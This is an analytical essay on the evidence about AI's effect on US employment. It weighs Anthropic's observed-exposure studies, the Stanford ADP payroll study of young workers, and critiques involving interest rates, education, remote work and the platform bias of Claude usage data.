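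McCrory also cited the wider economy. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was about one job opening for every unemployed person, and employment among people aged 25 to 54 was close to its highest level in decades. He acknowledged that young people were finding it harder to get exposed jobs, but said it was difficult to separate AI's effect from other causes. According to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), he said the US labor market had cooled more since 2022 than in any other period on record outside a recession.

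Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much more pessimistic. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Even 10% unemployment would mean about 10 million more unemployed people. If they all came from the most exposed quarter, that group's unemployment rate would be about 27%, which every version of the test would detect.

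Amodei argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it is a "general labor substitute for humans." When machines took over farm work, people could move to factories and offices. If AI can do most kinds of mental work, and improves from the simplest tasks to the most skilled, displaced workers have fewer jobs to move into. In a January 2026 essay he warned that this could create a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or very poorly paid. He also expects AI to spread faster than past technologies, which would leave people less time to adjust.

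His public position has shifted since then. In May 2026 he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people might concentrate on the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. This resembles the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases demand for something so much that total use rises. In June he was more pessimistic again, saying lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for measures such as wage insurance and a universal basic income.

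McCrory thinks AI has so far made skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them. He notes that no occupation has all its tasks handled by Claude, and that people with more expertise in a subject succeed more often and recover better when Claude makes a mistake. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) also quotes him as saying that users with six months' practice are more successful with Claude and treat it more as a "thought partner", which he wouldn't expect if AI were good enough on its own.

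People who get poor results may stop using Claude before six months have passed, which weakens the evidence about experienced users. The need for human expertise also doesn't protect every job. If AI did half the work of ten accountants, all ten jobs would still include tasks that need an accountant, but the firm might need only five or six people unless demand for its services grew. Trace Cohen raised a related objection, that the effects may appear first in hiring, as firms recruit fewer juniors and take longer to fill vacancies (reported in The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic*, 2026).

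McCrory and Amodei are mostly talking about different periods, although Lichtenberg presents the essay as a rebuttal of Amodei. McCrory describes what has happened so far and forecasts one more year. Amodei's forecast of one to five years covers May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the fastest version of his forecast has not come true, but the slower versions still could. The two mainly disagree about whether AI will keep leaving important tasks to skilled people. McCrory's evidence comes from how people use today's models, while Amodei assumes much more capable ones.

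McCrory has given his own reasons why the effects might come later. According to 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, he said at a Harvard forum in September that companies have to reorganize their data and give models the right background information before they benefit much, and that this is expensive. Unemployment could stay low while they do this, even if the models could already replace many workers.

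Anthropic's economic scenarios for 2030, which McCrory helped develop and which were published in September 2026 in *What will our economic future look like?*, also allow for Amodei's forecast. Unemployment stays within its historical range in the "modest" scenario and in the "substantial" one, even though AI can do half of all knowledge work in the "substantial" scenario. Unemployment rises beyond the level of a typical recession only in the "extreme" scenario, where AI does nearly all knowledge work without help and creates almost no new tasks for people. Anthropic thinks this would probably require rapid adoption and AI systems that improve themselves. Some outside economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

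## Hiring of workers aged 22 to 25

A firm that needs fewer junior staff can stop hiring them without laying anyone off, so unemployment in the occupation may stay flat even though fewer people can enter it. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer because of AI. She does not count toward programmers' unemployment rate, whether she takes a different job, keeps looking for her first one or goes back to school.

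Massenkoff and McCrory found flat unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, so they also measured hiring directly. In November 2026, Irwin and Brown reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

### Following people from one month to the next

The CPS interviews each household for four consecutive months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for four more, so economists can match most respondents to their answers from the month before. Massenkoff and McCrory counted a new job whenever someone aged 22 to 25 reported a job they had not had the previous month, then sorted the new jobs by the observed exposure of the occupation. The job-finding rate is the percentage of people in this age group who start such a job in a given month. It includes graduates starting their first job, because people are counted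 whether or not they had a previous occupation.

The rates at which workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed and zero-exposure occupations diverged in 2024, after large swings in 2020 and 2021. Entry into zero-exposure jobs held steady at about 2% a month, while entry into the most exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point. Over the period since ChatGPT's release, the job-finding rate in exposed occupations averaged 14% lower than in 2022, a result that Massenkoff and McCrory call "just barely statistically significant". They found no such drop for workers over 25.

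A half-point fall from a rate of about 2% is a 25% fall. The 14% figure is smaller because it is an average that includes 2023, before the gap opened, while the half-point fall describes where the rate ended up. The figures below are invented and assume that entry into exposed jobs also started at 2%.

| Year | Monthly entry into exposed jobs | Change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.00% | |
| 2023 | 2.00% | 0% |
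| 2024 | 1.66% | −17% |
| 2025 | 1.50% | −25% |
| Average, 2023–25 | 1.72% | −14% |

If the decline is real, the average therefore understates the recent gap. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory wrote in his July 2026 essay that this hiring had softened over the previous year.

TechInformed reports that the study's original chart of these two rates had the labels for the most exposed and zero-exposure groups swapped, and that Anthropic corrected it on March 8, three days after publication. Readers of the original chart would have concluded that young people were losing access to jobs like cooking and bartending.

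### How strong the evidence is

Economists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The 14% estimate is barely significant, so the range of plausible effects around it must run from almost nothing to about 28%.

The range is wide partly because few survey respondents start a new job in any month. The CPS covers around 100,000 people, according to Atkinson and Yamco. If 5,000 of them were aged 22 to 25, a rate of 2% would be 100 new jobs a month, and a half-point fall would be 25 fewer. A count of 100 often varies by ten or more in either direction by chance, so a single month's rate is unreliable.

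Massenkoff and McCrory ran five tests, covering unemployment among all exposed workers, unemployment among the young, insurance claims, hiring of the young, and hiring of older workers. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 23%. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 1% here, and a barely significant result would not meet that threshold. The tests overlap, so these figures are only a rough guide.

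Massenkoff and McCrory took the 22-to-25 age range from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) rather than finding it by searching through the data. That paper had already reported that employment of workers this age was falling in exposed occupations, and had attributed the fall mainly to slower hiring. If Massenkoff and McCrory's hiring test counts as a single check of that finding, the usual 5% significance threshold is fair. It would be a stretch to treat the test alone as strong evidence either way.

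Atkinson and Yamco found a similar pattern in the CPS using the 2023 ratings (β), people aged 20 to 24, and 12-month averages to reduce noise. They measured the share of people entering the labor force who found work in their first month instead of becoming unemployed. For young entrants, this rate has fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023 in the most exposed third of occupations and has held steady in the least exposed third. They checked past business cycles and concluded that this was not typical cyclical behavior.

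The effect on the whole economy is small. According to Atkinson and Yamco, the share of young people working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Their study uses the same survey respondents as Anthropic's, so it is not independent confirmation, and an unrepresentative sample of young people would bias both results.

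### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by three Stanford University researchers, uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The latest version covers firms with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026. Those firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in a given month, so even a narrow age group includes many people. Payroll records also don't depend on anyone remembering or describing their job correctly, though job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample.

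The Stanford economists divide occupations into fifths by their 2023 ratings and count how many people of each age hold jobs in each fifth. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 of these workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there would have been 110 at the end if employment had kept pace with the other three fifths. There were 89, which is 19% below 110, the study's headline figure.

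Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew about 10% in the two most exposed fifths. Employment across all ages rose about 4% in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The authors see no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

Employment can fall because fewer people are hired or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so layoffs can't explain the employment gap between them. The gap in hiring rates opened after 2022, consistent with Massenkoff and McCrory's finding.

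The Stanford study also has some bearing on the half weight that observed exposure gives to augmentative use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to compare occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude with occupations where they mostly collaborate with it. With overall use held constant, employment of the youngest workers fell by about 10 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation higher in automated use. Augmentative use had no significant association with young workers' employment, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. These are only correlations, but a weight of zero might be better than a half for predicting the employment of young workers.

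### What changed between versions

Massenkoff and McCrory quote the Stanford result as a fall of 6–16%. The two figures come from different comparisons in the November 2025 version. The 6% is how far employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by September 2025. The 16% is their decline relative to young workers in the least exposed occupations, from a regression that controls for anything affecting a whole firm. If a software company cuts its entire staff by a tenth, the cut is not counted as an effect of AI.

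| Version | Data through | Headline figure | Adjusted for firm-wide changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Yes |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Yes |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | No |

The last of the three headline figures measures something different from the first two, so the steady increase in the table overstates how much the shortfall widened. By the newer method, it went from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

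Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasize the simpler comparison because it requires no modeling choices. They had also improved the matching of ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations from workers' other records. These changes hardly affected the simpler comparison but weakened the earlier one. Under the August 2025 sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (roughly percent) and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated decline for the next most exposed fifth grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points.

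With looser sample rules, both estimates are significant, at 6.8 and 11.3 log points. The direction of the result is therefore fairly stable, but its size depends on which firms the sample includes. Under the looser rules, the decline is also larger in the second most exposed fifth than in the most exposed fifth, which fits poorly with a simple explanation based on AI.

The authors have become more cautious in other ways. In November 2025 they wrote that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models were widely used, including during the pandemic. In the 2026 version they acknowledge that the trends were already diverging before ChatGPT. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they accept that the sensitivity of the firm-level estimates raises legitimate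 questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

### How independent the two studies are

The Anthropic study uses a household survey, the CPS, to measure who has started a job, while the Stanford study uses ADP records to count who is on the payroll. Because the data come from different sources, neither a quirk of the CPS sample nor the mix of firms that buy ADP's services can have produced both results.

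The two studies' exposure measures are much less independent. The Stanford study mainly uses the 2023 ratings, which also determine which tasks can count toward observed exposure. Its analysis of automated use relies on the Anthropic Economic Index, which also supplies the rest of the Anthropic score. If the 2023 raters misjudged a large occupation, both teams could have put its workers in the wrong group. However, the Stanford results were similar under five other measures, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

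Both studies also cover the same country in the same years, so anything besides AI that hurt young office workers after 2022 would appear in both, however good the data. Most of the objections are about what those other causes might have been.

### Where the missing recruits went

Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones, or returned to school. They add that surveys may measure job changes less accurately than other outcomes, citing Fujita, Moscarini and Postel-Vinay (2024).

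If young people changed employers less often, job starts would fall even if just as many young people had jobs. This may explain part of the CPS result, since workers are leaving jobs less often almost everywhere. It can't explain the payroll result, because people who stay in exposed jobs remain on the payroll.

Many young people seem to have taken other work. In the Stanford data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds only 1.9% lower. Massenkoff and McCrory saw no increase in entry into zero-exposure jobs, but the two rates they charted leave out moderately exposed occupations. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer might take one of these jobs instead, such as teacher or sales manager.

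AI could have caused the hiring slowdown even if young workers took other jobs or stayed in school, since people would do either if AI had closed off the jobs they wanted. These possibilities matter more for judging how much harm the slowdown did, because someone who finds equally good work elsewhere has lost little.

The apparent decline could also come from survey error. If a respondent describes the same job differently in two months, it may look like a new one. These mistakes would create a false decline only if they became less common after 2023 specifically among young people entering exposed occupations, which is possible but has no obvious cause.

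### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

The most detailed criticism of the Stanford study came from two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*. They argue that the more likely cause is the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022 and were the sharpest in four decades. They consider information, finance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

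Their strongest evidence is about timing. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Nearly half of the fall in employment for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened the ChatGPT API to businesses only that March, and it did not release a corporate version of ChatGPT until August. Firms could hardly have reorganized their work around AI so quickly.

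In February 2026, the Stanford economists partly conceded the objection about timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They wrote that once they control for firm-wide changes, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. Massenkoff and McCrory's two rates also diverge in 2024, so the objection is much weaker against their result.

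The two sides disagree about which jobs interest rates affect most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how employment in each occupation responded to past rate changes, and found that AI-exposed jobs were less sensitive on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left their result almost unchanged. But the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected technology firms. They also don't distinguish young workers from older ones.

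A related explanation is that technology firms overhired during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. A 2022 change in US tax law also made software development more expensive by ending the immediate deduction of its costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis without computer occupations, and again without technology firms, and got similar results.

They also measured how much of the decline reversed the pandemic boom. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had returned the gap to its old level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterward. A return to normal should have stopped at the old level, so overhiring is a poor explanation for most of the later decline.

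### Why a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 loses its 25-year-olds, who turn 26, and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by a quarter. Each older group stays the same size because as many workers age into it as age out.

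This is a good reason to be cautious about the Stanford study, which counts everyone in a job. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would shrink the youngest group faster there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms have cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than this would explain. They find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the normal inflow of young workers differs less between more and less exposed jobs.

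The argument doesn't apply to Massenkoff and McCrory's test, because they count new jobs directly. A general freeze on hiring into exposed occupations should have reduced job starts among older workers as well, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no such decrease. However, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. Both findings could be true if employers filled more of their remaining junior openings with experienced applicants, but neither dataset can confirm that.

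### Education and remote work

Adjusting for education weakens the Stanford result far more than adjusting for interest rates does. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after various adjustments.

| Adjusted for | Relative change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
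| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last figure is not statistically significant, and the figure adjusted for education alone is significant only at the 10% level. In occupations where most workers have degrees, employment of young workers has fallen overall, and exposure makes little difference.

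Adjusting for education gives the smaller figure, which is better if college-level jobs declined for a reason other than AI, such as the pandemic's damage to students' skills. But AI may be hurting these jobs because it is good at what colleges teach, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect being studied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates, so there are few jobs with similar education levels to compare.

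Remote work is another possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Junior staff learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms may hire fewer of them. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied online profiles and job postings and found that remote work, not AI exposure, accounted for the fall. The Stanford team ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's records and found the opposite. The disagreement is unresolved, but it must come mostly from the data or from how each team defined a junior worker.

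### Evidence from other surveys and from 2026

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much larger relative decline in young workers' employment in their ADP payroll data than in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. In the ADP data, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it fell by 2.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

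The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is over 20 points in both. Most of the discrepancy is in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did relatively well in the national survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain part of the discrepancy. ADP's customers are also larger than the average firm, and young people they didn't hire may have found work at smaller firms. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole US economy.

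A general shortage of job openings may affect young people more than AI does. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) relates CPS outcomes to five possible causes. From April 2023 to December 2025, unemployment rose by 3.5 percentage points among 18- to 24-year-olds and by 0.6 points among people aged 25 to 64. The decline in job openings accounted for the largest share, and growing demand for AI skills for about a third. That demand is measured by the number of job advertisements asking for AI skills, which may show that employers expect more of beginners but is weak evidence of whether AI is doing beginners' work.

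The rise in youth unemployment is compatible with Massenkoff and McCrory's finding of flat unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, because the St. Louis figure includes people who have never had a job and their figure can't include them.

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France, reports that hiring of young people on permanent contracts in France has also fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, as in the United States. Total employment at firms that report using AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms. The French result makes a purely American cause, such as the 2022 tax change, less likely, but higher interest rates could still be a cause because they rose in Europe too.

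As a next step, Massenkoff and McCrory proposed following recent graduates with qualifications in exposed fields. Fairlie and Wu did something similar in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), using CPS data for June, July and August 2026. They reasoned that 2026 might be the first year with enough AI use at work to affect graduates. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

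Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who had stopped looking for work but said they wanted a job, a group the official unemployment rate leaves out. Including them added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. If AI had been pushing large numbers of graduates out of the labor force against their will, this broader measure should have risen. It would not detect graduates who took jobs they were overqualified for, or who went back to school and no longer wanted work.

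## The dispute over relying on Claude data

Observed exposure depends on what people do with Claude, but most people who use AI at work use other products. Yin and Ogut cite a national survey from late 2024 in which 73% of workers who used generative AI on the job used ChatGPT, 46% used Google's Gemini and 12% used Claude, with some using more than one. These shares may have changed by August 2025, when Anthropic took the first of its two samples. But if people bring different work to Claude than to ChatGPT, the scores will be too high for some occupations and too low for others.

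### Which work appears in the data

Computing makes up far more of Claude's use than of US employment. The table gives Yin and Ogut's figures for February 2026, three months after the second sample.

| Job category | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude chat | Share of API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
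| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Business and financial | 6.7% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Computing's share of chat conversations is about 9.5 times its share of jobs. Other white-collar work is much closer to proportional, with management, business and office work at 60% to 80% of their share of jobs. In Yin and Ogut's table, business and financial work has a smaller share of Claude use than of jobs in both channels, although they write that it is also overrepresented.

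These shares measure work rather than people, so a biologist's request for help with a script counts toward computing. Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users showed that the user base also leans toward computing.

Claude use leans toward computing, but this has a limited effect on observed exposure because a task only has to reach 100 observations to pass. Suppose a task would appear 150 times if Claude use matched the workforce. A computing task would instead appear about 1,400 times and a management task about 90 times, so only the computing task would pass. If they were ten times as common, both would pass. The bias is therefore worst for moderately common tasks in office jobs outside computing. It hardly matters for truck drivers, since most of their tasks would fail the feasibility test anyway.

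### Anthropic's stake in the results

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what the study finds. Its economists chose the threshold and the weights, and Claude labeled the data. Evidence that Claude already does a lot of office work could help sell it, while evidence that nobody has lost a job to AI could reassure regulators and the public, so it is hard to say which results the company would prefer.

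Anthropic's economists have published findings that seem at odds with Amodei's warnings about job losses. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasted an earlier Economic Index report with those warnings, and Fortune (2026) did the same with McCrory's July essay. This suggests that the economists can disagree with Amodei in public, but their work could still be biased, because a reassuring finding may suit the company whatever its chief executive says.

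Massenkoff and McCrory don't discuss the conflict of interest, but their scores are public, their method can take other usage data, and outside economists Martha Gimbel, Anders Humlum, Evan Rose and Nathan Wilmers commented on earlier versions of the study.

The public data are the best of these safeguards. The unemployment and hiring tests use a government survey, so anyone can rerun them with the released scores or with different cutoffs. Yin and Ogut could write their critique only because Anthropic had released its data. But outsiders can't read the conversations, so they can't check whether Claude matched them to the right tasks or correctly identified which conversations were automated.

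Other companies' data are less useful at present because those companies have published less. Calculating observed exposure requires counts for individual O\*NET tasks and a record of how people used the AI for each one. According to Yin and Ogut, OpenAI's public figures cover only broad groups of occupations. Microsoft has released a score for each occupation, based on about 200,000 Copilot conversations from September 2024. Bick and colleagues note that Google's task-level data on Gemini are not public.

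The outside comments are the weakest safeguard. An acknowledgment doesn't show what a commenter objected to or whether the paper changed in response. One of the four commenters, Wilmers, has since worked closely with Anthropic as first author of *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with Massenkoff and McCrory. That doesn't make his March comments less independent, but he can no longer serve as an outside check. Readers who distrust Anthropic can put more weight on studies that don't use Claude data, such as the Yale Budget Lab's work on the mix of occupations, which also found little change.

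### How the choice of platform can bias an estimate

Yin and Ogut, of Northwestern University and the American Institutes for Research, published the most detailed critique in May 2026. They argue that a score built from a company's usage records combines how exposed an occupation is with how heavily that occupation uses the company's product. They write this as:

measured exposure = representation × true exposure + task selection + noise

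Representation is an occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of jobs. It is about 9.5 for computing in the Claude chat application. Task selection means that people may bring an unusual mix of their tasks to the platform.

The errors from relying on Claude data aren't random, because the occupations where people use Claude most tend to be those where AI is most useful. Collecting more conversations from the same users wouldn't correct them.

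Relying on Claude data can mislead. Suppose programmers and bookkeepers both have AI do 30% of their work, but the programmers use Claude and the bookkeepers use ChatGPT. A score based on Claude data would count the programmers as exposed and the bookkeepers as unexposed.

- If AI cuts employment by 3% in both occupations, the two fall together, and a difference-in-differences comparison finds no effect.
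- If AI has no effect but high interest rates cut programmers' employment by 3%, the comparison blames AI for the whole 3%.

The first error is a particular concern for Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment test. If many workers in the zero-exposure group were using ChatGPT heavily, the test would understate any harm from AI. Most of that group does physical work, which limits the problem.

### Ten versions of the same regression

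Yin and Ogut ran one regression ten times with different exposure scores to see how much the choice of platform matters. They used 13.1 million American Community Survey responses from 2015 to 2024, covering wage and salary workers aged 16 to 64. The regression tests whether employment in more exposed occupations fell relative to other occupations in 2023 and 2024.

Five of the ten scores are shares of Claude conversations, three from the chat application and two from the API. Two come from Microsoft's Copilot, and three are versions of observed exposure. To make the results comparable, the authors report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each score, which is about 13 percentage points for observed exposure.

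They also tried to correct the scores by dividing each occupation's score by its representation on the platform, a method called workforce reweighting. The table shows six of the ten estimates, with and without the two worst pandemic years.

| Exposure score | Change in employment (points) | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
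| Share of Claude chat, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Share of API traffic, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Copilot | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

In the full sample, reweighting shrinks the observed exposure estimate by 93% and the Copilot estimate by 42%, as Copilot's use is closer to the makeup of the workforce. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range for the true effect. The range is valid only if people's choice of tasks within an occupation biases the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations does. They call this plausible but say current data can't confirm it.

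Reweighting also weakens the link between observed exposure and official job projections, a link that Massenkoff and McCrory had offered as some validation of their measure. Before reweighting, an occupation one standard deviation higher in observed exposure has projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower over the decade. Afterward the difference is 0.38 points, a drop of 45%. Both estimates are imprecise, and their 95% confidence intervals, about 0.35 to 1.05 and about 0.04 to 0.72, overlap considerably.

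The paper's headline comparison is that the employment estimates differ by a factor of 1.9 depending on the platform. The text describes this as the range across all ten scores, but it is correct only for the eight that haven't been reweighted. Across all ten, the largest estimate is 22 times the smallest.

### How much applies to the published scores

Yin and Ogut describe observed exposure as weighted by shares of Claude conversations, which doesn't match the published formula. This matters less for their starting estimates, because they appear to have used the real scores there. Their scores cover 756 occupations and have a maximum of 0.745, the same as the released data, and the link between their scores and the job projections is close to the one Massenkoff and McCrory reported.

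The mismatch matters much more for the reweighted estimates. Suppose two occupations each have 1% of US jobs and an observed exposure of 0.6. One accounts for 5% of Claude conversations and the other for 0.5%, so their representation is 5 and 0.5. Dividing by representation changes their scores to 0.12 and 1.2. The published formula had not raised the first occupation's score for its extra conversations, so the division creates a tenfold difference where there was none to remove.

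Reweighting also makes an occupation's score depend on its size. If the number of cashiers doubled and nothing else changed, their reweighted score would double, even though no cashier's job would be more exposed. This is probably why large occupations such as office clerks and cashiers rise to the top. The figures of 0.38 and −0.010 are therefore not corrected values for observed exposure, and the 45% and 93% reductions don't measure how much Claude's user base contributes to the study's results.

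The pandemic is a better explanation for the −0.139 estimate. In 2020 and 2021, people in less exposed jobs were more likely to be out of work, which lowered their average employment for the years before 2023. When they returned to work, employment in exposed jobs appeared to fall by comparison. Without those two years the estimate is −0.003, which leaves almost nothing for reweighting to remove. This is consistent with the Anthropic study, which found no clear effect, although the estimates based on Claude chat and on Copilot remain clearly negative.

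None of these figures is a reliable estimate of AI's effect on employment. Yin and Ogut report in one section that none of seven scores shows a difference in trends between more and less exposed occupations before ChatGPT, but in their appendix six of the seven do, even with the pandemic years excluded. The ten regressions also cover different workers, because some occupation codes don't match. The regression for observed exposure uses 8.6 million responses, while the one for Copilot uses 12.3 million. Yin and Ogut reply that they don't need the trends to match, since their point is that the answer changes with the platform. That is fair, but some of the change could come from the different samples.

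The paper's examples of occupations that move up and down the ranking don't apply to the published observed exposure scores. In the paper, customer service representatives rise 145 places after reweighting, which is impossible for an occupation that Anthropic ranks second. According to a note under the chart, the paper starts from a ranking by share of Claude chat. Its claim that reweighting shifts exposure from highly skilled work toward service and office jobs therefore describes a change from that ranking. Observed exposure already had customer service representatives and data entry keyers near the top.

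Their hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund has a similar problem. They find that using Claude data would direct 39% of the money to a different, better-paid set of occupations. But they are comparing allocation by share of Claude conversations with allocation by share of employment. Neither method uses observed exposure, and the second would give money to food preparation workers simply because there are many of them.

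Two other results are more of a problem for the Anthropic study. The first is that the most exposed group depends heavily on which score is used. Yin and Ogut compared the top quarter of occupations by observed exposure with the top quarter by four other scores. The overlap, counting occupations on both lists as a share of those on either, was 0.19 to 0.28. If the lists are equally long, they have about 32% to 44% of their occupations in common. Three of the four alternatives are shares of Claude use, which depend on the volume of use, so a low overlap is unsurprising. The fourth is Copilot's score, and even with that one more than half of the occupations differ. Yin and Ogut didn't rerun the unemployment comparison with the new groups, so their paper doesn't show whether the flat result would change.

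The second result concerns the job projections. Replacing observed exposure with other measures gives estimates of both signs:

| Measure of AI exposure or use | Change in projected growth per standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Copilot score | −1.50 |
| Observed exposure | −0.70 |
| Share of Claude chat, February 2026 | −0.68 |
| Share of Claude chat, December 2024 | +0.43 (not significant) |
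| Share of workers who use AI, from a survey | +1.67 |
| ChatGPT use | +1.74 |

The ChatGPT figure is weak evidence, because OpenAI's data divide all work into five groups and give every occupation in a group the same value. The survey figure covers 270 occupations, some with as few as five respondents. Even so, it suggests that official forecasters expect faster growth in jobs where more workers use AI. Observed exposure could still correctly identify the jobs at risk, since automated use may have a different effect from workers' own use. But its agreement with the projections depends heavily on whose data are used to calculate the score, so that agreement does little to validate the measure.

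Scores based on Claude use can also change quickly. Between August and November 2025, the dates of the two samples behind observed exposure, 27.5% of occupations moved into a different quarter of the ranking by share of Claude chat. Combining usage with the 2023 ratings reduces the effect. Yin and Ogut got employment estimates between −0.083 and −0.120 using five samples from December 2024 to February 2026, and the differences are small compared with the margin of error.

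### Chat and API estimates with opposite signs

Yin and Ogut write that all ten of their employment estimates are negative, and that replacing chat data with API data changes the sign from negative to positive every time. Both statements match their tables, but they refer to different sets of scores.

The ten scores include plain shares of API traffic, and the estimates based on those shares are negative. The positive estimates come from a separate exercise that combined the usage data from each channel with the 2023 ratings and the time spent on each task.

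| Sample | Chat, plain share | API, plain share | Chat, combined score | API, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.144 | −0.087 | +0.015 |
| November 2025 | – | – | −0.098 | +0.041 |
| February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.152 | −0.076 | +0.055 |

None of the positive estimates is statistically significant. The contrast also does not hold without the data from 2020 and 2021. The chat estimates become +0.006, +0.048 and +0.069, the API estimates become −0.042, −0.047 and +0.025, and none of the six is significant. The signs are then the opposite of those in the paper in two of the three samples, and both are positive in the third. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that data from the two channels lead to contradictory conclusions about AI and jobs.

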